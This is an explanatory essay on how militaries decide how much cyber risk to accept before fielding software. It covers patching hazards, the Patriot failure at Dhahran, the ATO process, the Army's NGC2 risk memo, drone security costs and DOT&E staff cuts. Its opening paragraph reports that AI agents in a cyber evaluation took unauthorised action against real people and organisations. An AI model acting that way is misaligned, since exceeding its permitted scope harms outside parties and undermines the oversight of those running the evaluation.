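Armed forces can use the same models to find their own flaws before an enemy does. At $168 a run, the model itself would cost much less than a human red team. They should test on an isolated copy of the network, because AISI has reported that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

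### What rushed patches can break

The NCSC responded to AISI's results by urging organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The number of patches makes it difficult to install them that quickly. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October.

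If a weapon's next update contains 200 fixes and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something, the update has an 18 percent chance of causing at least one fault. A fix may slow a program by five milliseconds, which an office worker would not notice, but a computer that corrects a gun's aim 100 times a second has only ten milliseconds for each correction. Removing components that the weapon doesn't use reduces the number of fixes and flaws.

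A fatal failure in 1991 shows the danger of late and incomplete patches, although no cyberattack was involved. A Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO found that the battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, during which a tiny error in converting time had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong place. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the error in little more than a minute, but the operators did not know how often to do it.

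Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explained in 1992 that an earlier update had made the problem worse. It had improved the time conversion in some parts of the program but not others, so errors that had cancelled out no longer did.

A weapon can keep its old software in a separate part of memory and return to it if a security update fails. The old version still has the vulnerability that the update was meant to fix, so an enemy who can make the new version fail could bring the vulnerability back. The computer can prevent this by blocking older versions once the crew has confirmed that the update works.

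Technicians can change the gateway in front of the weapon within hours to block the kind of message that exploits the flaw. The weapon can then keep working on its old software while engineers test the update.

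## Deciding how much cyber risk to accept before fielding

Testing and patching never remove every flaw from a system, so someone has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough for soldiers to use it. In the United States, an official formally accepts that risk and lets a unit use the system by granting an authorisation to operate (ATO). Officials, soldiers and manufacturers disagree about how much evidence the official needs before signing and how long a unit should wait.

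### Who signs, and on what evidence

US law makes the head of each government agency responsible for protecting its information systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates this responsibility to the armed services, which appoint authorising officials, often generals or civilians of similar rank. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff.

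These officials follow the Risk Management Framework, a procedure written by the US standards agency NIST. The team developing a system first rates how sensitive the system's data are, then selects security controls from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000. Controls are safeguards such as encryption, access limits and activity logs, and most military systems need several hundred. The contractor puts the controls in place and collects evidence, such as scan results and written procedures. An assessor checks the evidence and reports the remaining weaknesses, and the official decides whether to accept the risk they pose. An outside company can do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the risk.

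An approval covers a system's use by particular people for a particular mission. A map program approved for staff officers in a guarded headquarters may therefore need another approval before soldiers carry it to the front on tablets.

The quality of the evidence varies widely. Carroll found that some officials gave approval by phone, some relied on documents alone, and others sent people to inspect the system. An assessor who doesn't understand the software may complete the checklist and still miss the most serious risk. *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, quotes security engineer Magdalena LoGrande as saying that a system can be secure without an ATO or insecure with one.

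### A drone swarm in search of approval

Carroll illustrates the process with an invented case based partly on practitioners' experiences. A manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, wants to give an AI-controlled drone swarm to Air Force, Army and Navy units. The manager first has to find an official with authority over the swarm. There is no central directory of such officials, and the candidates include the Air Force official for aircraft and the Army official for base security. Even the right official may have a backlog of more than a year, as happened with at least one real programme.

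The manager then spends weeks or months getting access to the websites that hold the official's forms. The assessor has one or two weeks to examine the swarm and has never worked with AI. After months in a queue, the application comes back because a document is missing. The Air Force official eventually approves the swarm for one year, since its funding is not guaranteed beyond that. The Army official dislikes the Air Force's paperwork and refuses to accept the approval, so the manager prepares a new application. The swarm also uses raw intelligence data, so it needs a third approval, this one from the intelligence agencies.

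Little of this time is spent looking for flaws in the swarm. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 real projects, in which approval took up to 36 months and waits for login credentials or website access delayed more than half of the projects. Carroll found no reliable government figures on how long approvals take, so it is unclear how typical these projects are.

The people involved also have different incentives. The Pentagon judges programme managers on delivering equipment on time and within budget, while authorising officials answer for breaches but not for delays. Often an official can get a manager to spend money on security only by threatening to withhold approval. Soldiers are more likely to suffer from slow or faulty software than from a targeted cyberattack, so they may regard security features as a nuisance.

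### One-time approval and continuous monitoring

An authorization to operate (ATO) can last up to three years, but the software may change every few weeks. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports that Anduril planned to spend three weeks developing NGC2, the Army's new command network, before each field test. At one new version every three weeks, the software would go through 52 versions during a three-year ATO, and the official who granted it might have assessed only the first.

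The rules require a programme to report significant changes but do not define "significant" precisely. A manager with an urgent fix may have to choose between installing it without permission and waiting months for a review.

With continuous monitoring, a programme keeps checking its system after approval. Software records each change, scans for newly discovered flaws and raises an alert if a control stops working. This has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll found that programmes rarely meet it because they lack the staff and automation. A monitoring team with administrator access to a program it doesn't understand may also accidentally shut that program down.

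Continuous authorisation goes further, because the official approves the process that produces the software instead of each version. Every new version must pass the same automated tests and scans before release. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, adopted this approach in 2018, and the Pentagon set department-wide criteria in 2024. Continuous authorisation speeds up fixes but not the first approval. It also makes the build system a more valuable target, since an intruder there could send out malware through an already approved process, much as Russian spies did at SolarWinds.

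### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's acting CIO in 2025, called ATOs "archaic" and promised to scrap the framework. That spring she launched Software Fast Track to approve software sooner by using component lists, outside assessments and automated analysis. On 24 September 2025 the Pentagon, which had adopted the name Department of War that month, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC) to replace the framework.

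CSRMC has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. A programme is supposed to include security in the first design, test the system under stress before full use, and then monitor it continuously with automated alerts. Officials are also supposed to concentrate on the most important controls and reuse each other's assessments.

The original policy was only two pages long, and a government shutdown delayed the plan for carrying it out. LoGrande asked AFCEA whether the policy was "just a name change", since the old framework had already been moving towards continuous monitoring. In spring 2026 Second Front's *A CISO's Guide to the DoD ATO* reported that the Pentagon had not yet published detailed guidance and that most programmes were using the old framework. Second Front sells a platform that helps software companies get approval, which gives it a commercial interest in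 the subject but also good reason to follow the rules closely.

In August, Carroll judged CSRMC too new to assess. She expects it to help most with programs that run in the cloud and is less sure it will help with drone swarms and other equipment at the front. The parts of a battlefield network that an enemy can reach most easily may therefore benefit least.

Congress also used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to require deadlines for approval decisions, a way to appeal against delays, and written reasons when an official misses a deadline. Carroll considers this the only reform that changes the officials' incentives. Its success will depend on whether they respond by finding flaws sooner or by signing with less evidence.

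Arrington does not want to relax every rule. After leaving the Pentagon, Arrington (2026) argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* against loosening the certification that contractors need to show they protect government data on their own computers.

### The Army memo on NGC2

The NGC2 prototype became the best-known test of how much risk to accept. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the prototype's authorising official, signed an internal memo about it on 5 September 2025, less than two months after Anduril won the contract. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes three main problems.

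The first was that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or duties. An enemy who captured a supply clerk's unlocked tablet might have learned the position of every unit in the system.

The prototype also kept no log of what users did. If someone leaked a list of gun positions, investigators could not have used the system to find out which account had opened it.

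Finally, the prototype ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Code scanners often flag problems that an attacker could not exploit, so these totals do not show how many of the flaws were exploitable.

These problems were worse in combination because an intruder who got in through a flawed application might have been able to read everything without leaving a trace. Chiulli therefore warned that an enemy could gain "persistent undetectable access" and wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". According to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also saw signs of a "rush" to add capabilities without proper oversight.

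### The replies

Anduril said that it had already addressed the concerns and that the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had simply turned on security features that its Lattice software already had but the initial prototype did not include. His explanation is plausible for access limits and logs, which developers often leave off in an early trial, but it does not explain the unassessed applications, which other companies had written.

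A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Even if that is true, NGC2 could still be insecure, because Chiulli's main complaints were about how the whole system controlled its users and applications.

Leonel Garciga, then the Army's CIO and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing flaws. He said the Army had solved many of the problems within days or weeks and thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, The Sunday Guardian reported.

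Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, arguing that Chiulli should have talked to the people responsible. A written record lets a later official check whether anyone fixed a flaw, though a conversation may well get it fixed sooner. Without a written record, the public would probably never have learned of these problems. The memo does not seem to have hurt Chiulli's career, since the Army now lists him as its acting CIO.

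The Army kept using the prototype. In the same month as the memo, soldiers used it to fire 26 howitzer missions at Fort Carson, Colorado, according to Anduril. Using it was a reasonable risk on a training range if the crews had ordinary safety checks and the system held little sensitive data, but it would have been much harder to justify in a war.

### Evidence before the decision to scale

By the summer of 2026, Army officials said that every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). They also said the Army had excluded suppliers that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command had spent a year assessing the system's defences alongside the field tests and had passed its findings to the developers.

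In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. The Army did not say what they found. The episode suggests that the Army can now see much more of what happens inside NGC2, but a false alarm in combat could cut a unit off from a program it needs.

The developers also changed how soldiers log in. An earlier version made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders asked for a single login, with further checks in the background. This is probably safer as well as quicker, because soldiers who struggle with a password tend to write it down or leave the tablet unlocked.

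These changes address the unassessed applications fairly directly. There is less public evidence on the other two problems. The Army has not published a test showing that soldiers can open only the data their jobs require, or that the system records every user's actions. When the Army announced in July that NGC2 was ready to scale, it gave no cyber test results and did not say whether the opposing force at Fort Irwin had tried to break into the network. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, does not appear to have made any evaluation of NGC2 public either.

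The Army may have good results that it has kept secret. It could publish some of them safely, because confirming that every user's actions are logged would do little to help an enemy. Until it does, the claim that it has fixed the main problems is believable but based largely on statements from officials and companies that want NGC2 to succeed.

The July exercise also may have had little influence on whether the Army expanded NGC2. Williams (2026) had reported a month earlier, in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*, that the Army already planned to link two divisions through the system.

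### The argument for speed

Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll defended the July decision by saying that the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". His argument for fielding NGC2 before testing its security more thoroughly needs four premises:

1. The side that can find and strike targets faster will win.
2. NGC2 makes the Army faster than its current systems do.
3. More security testing before fielding would cause a significant delay.
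4. The delay would do more harm than the flaws that testing would have removed.

The first premise is too strong, because speed alone does not win battles, but the weaker claim that speed gives an advantage is enough for the argument. The second premise is probably true but poorly documented. Anduril reported that crews using NGC2 at Fort Carson fired "in seconds" while crews with the old system struggled with delays, but it gave no measured times.

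The third premise is true of the present approval process, but much of the delay comes from paperwork and queues, which the Army could remove while keeping the tests. A former intelligence officer who was interviewed believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software faults were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's account of one case. If it is correct, it is a strong reason to approve urgent fixes quickly, but a weaker reason to field a new network without testing it.

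The fourth premise depends on how long flaws last. Suppose testing takes *D* months and would remove a flaw that otherwise lasts *F* months from now. Let *q* be the chance that such a flaw exists and an enemy would exploit it in battle. As in the earlier comparison, *g* is the gain from a network that works and *l* the loss from one that an enemy breaks, but here both are relative to fighting with the old systems. If a battle is equally likely in any month, testing first is better when

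*q* > (*D* / *F*) × *g* / (*g* + *l*).

For example, suppose testing takes six months, the flaw would otherwise last three years, and the loss would be four times the gain. Testing first is then better if *q* is more than about 3 percent. If the loss equals the gain, the threshold is about 8 percent.

But if the Army could find and fix the flaw within the same six months while soldiers used the system, the thresholds would rise to 20 and 50 percent. Driscoll's argument is much stronger if the Army fixes flaws quickly after fielding. Garciga's account of fixes within days or weeks supports him, but the weapon programme that had fixed only one of 20 known vulnerabilities by its next test is evidence against him.

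How much cyber risk to accept also depends on whether a country is already at war. Ukraine needs equipment this month, and a flaw that would matter in three years may never matter if the war ends first. The US Army is preparing for wars that may not happen, so it can usually wait longer.

### The case for testing first

Supporters of early testing often argue that late fixes cost more, but recent evidence is mixed. The software engineer Barry Boehm estimated in the 1980s that correcting an error after delivery could cost up to 100 times as much as correcting it at the start, though the ratio was far smaller for small projects. Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent sign that problems took longer to fix when developers found them later.

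The argument is stronger for weapons than for ordinary software. A developer can correct an error in a map program and send the update to every tablet overnight. But if a vehicle's brakes and radio share unprotected wiring, the army may have to take every vehicle out of service and rebuild it. NGC2's separate layers make late fixes easier, but a basic decision, such as how the data layer controls access, affects every application built on that layer.

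One reason to test a system is that people cannot sensibly accept a risk nobody has measured. Suppose a battery commander hears only that NGC2 is "very high risk". The commander might stop using it and lose its speed, or ignore the warning. If testers had found that an intruder could change coordinates but not block them, the commander could keep using the network and confirm each target by voice. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that the department needed to explain cybersecurity better to the users who decide whether a risk is acceptable.

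Programmes can test systems and still field them quickly. According to *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, Pentagon policy already requires cyber testing of all systems, including prototypes, during development, and the results are supposed to inform authorisation decisions. GAO has recommended that programmes involve testers from the start and test repeatedly as the design changes, partly on detailed computer models of the weapon. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

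Carroll proposes a small set of published minimum controls for the first approval, followed by AI red teams that attack the system throughout its life. She rejects a suggestion by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, to skip checks before approval, because fining a company afterwards would not undo a leak of secrets. She would also exclude nuclear command systems, advanced fighters and nuclear submarines from faster approval across the services. She acknowledges that her plan's central collection of test results would show an intruder the weaknesses of many systems at once.

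### Whether cheap drones need less security

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. If a drone will last only a few flights, spending months and thousands of dollars on its security seems wasteful.

Suppose a drone costs $500 and a tamper-resistant chip adds $50. A budget of $5 million buys 10,000 drones without the chip or about 9,090 with it. The chip is worthwhile only if it saves more than one drone in 11. Jamming, gunfire and crashes destroy so many small drones that protecting each one against laboratory analysis will often be a poor use of money.

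A captured drone endangers every other drone that shares its key. The crew can avoid this without buying any chips by having the ground control station create a new key for each drone.

Software shared by a fleet of drones deserves more protection than the airframe. Suppose an expert review of the flight software costs $200,000, the price of 400 drones, or 4 percent of the fleet. If the review would find and remove a flaw that could disable every drone, the review is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack is more than 4 percent. A drone's short life doesn't reduce this risk much, because its replacement will run the same software.

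Officials should judge a cheap drone by what it connects to as well as by its price. The control station may outlast hundreds of drones and connect to the rest of the army, so it needs full protection even when the drones are disposable. A drone that automatically sends targets to a shared map needs stricter checks than one that only shows video to its pilot, because a false report could mislead other units.

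### Security terms in contracts

A contractor only has to deliver what the contract requires. In 2021 GAO examined five weapon programmes and found that the Pentagon had awarded the contracts for three of them without any cybersecurity requirements. Some programmes later added vague terms. Contractors complained that phrases such as "cyber resilient" did not specify what the government wanted.

GAO looked for contracts that included a requirement, a standard for accepting or rejecting the work, and a way to check whether the work met that standard. For example, a contract could require a drone to reject unsigned commands. The acceptance standard could be that the drone rejects all 10,000 forged commands in a test, and government testers could check this on drones chosen at random from each batch. If the contract only requires the drone to be secure, the manufacturer can argue that it already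 is and charge extra for any change.

Only the Air Force had detailed, service-wide guidance on writing such terms. GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps produce their own. The Army did so in March 2022, and GAO closed that recommendation. The other two were still open in May 2026. Navy officials expected to finish new instructions by the end of fiscal 2028, more than seven years after GAO's report.

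Guidance alone doesn't guarantee better contracts. NGC2 was hosting unassessed applications more than three years after the Army issued its guidance. But the contract may have had good security terms that nobody had yet enforced, or the Army may have chosen to leave such terms until after the prototype. GAO looked at only five programmes, so its finding doesn't establish how common the omission was.

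### Staff cuts at the test office

The case for fielding systems quickly and fixing them later depends on having people who can find the flaws. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove functions that were redundant or not required by law.

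The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025 and removed 90 of them after the order. Some removals were harmless because the Pentagon had cancelled the programme or merged it with another. In other cases, DOT&E decided oversight was no longer necessary. The remaining 83 programmes amount to nearly three per civilian post, compared with fewer than two per filled post before the cuts. These ratios exclude military staff and any programmes added later.

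GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. A suspended support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and staff had fewer secure rooms for classified work.

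The employees who gave GAO much of this evidence have an interest in keeping their office large. But the loss of staff and data access is documented, and it probably affected oversight. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a serious fault because of the cuts, but such a fault might go undetected for years because fewer people are looking.

The problem is greatest for programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. DOT&E staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of these programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In a letter to Congress, GAO asked whether explicit rules were needed to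 guarantee that oversight.

In August the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter to Hegseth that called the cuts "costly and reckless" and said he had provided no analysis to justify them. DOT&E was studying its own workload in June, after Congress asked about it, but the study would have been more useful before the posts were cut.

### Approval in Britain, NATO and Germany

Britain has gone further than the United States in abandoning one-time approval. In 2023 its Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation with a policy called Secure by Design. Accreditation relied on a separate specialist to judge whether a system was secure enough. The senior official responsible for a programme now also answers for its cyber risk throughout its life. The team must plan security from the start, check its suppliers, test the controls and keep reassessing the risk, and receives no final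 certificate.

The British policy makes one person, the programme leader, responsible for both the harm from delay and the harm from a breach. Carroll points out that the Pentagon deliberately separates these responsibilities so that cost and deadlines do not override security. The British policy reduces the conflict between two officials, but a programme leader under pressure to deliver may judge the programme's risks too leniently. In 2025 the ministry published a list of seven unsolved problems with the policy, including how to train enough people and how to keep a system secure throughout its life. There is too little public evidence to tell whether British systems have become safer.

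NATO still requires formal accreditation for networks that handle its classified information. Each country normally approves its own systems. When several countries join their networks for a mission, their accreditation authorities have to agree on the terms. An ally with lax standards could give an intruder a way into everyone's data, but if every country repeated the others' tests, the network might not be ready when the mission began. The US services have the same difficulty accepting one another's approvals.

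Germany also keeps approval separate from the programme acquiring the equipment. A military accreditation authority within the Bundeswehr's cybersecurity centre approves its IT systems, while the civilian cybersecurity agency, the BSI, approves encryption and other security products for classified information. Approval before fielding could not have covered the malicious file that intruders reportedly put on Quantum Systems' update server, because the file did not exist yet. The plan to bring Delta into the German forces will raise a similar problem, because German officials must decide how to approve software that Ukraine keeps changing during a war.
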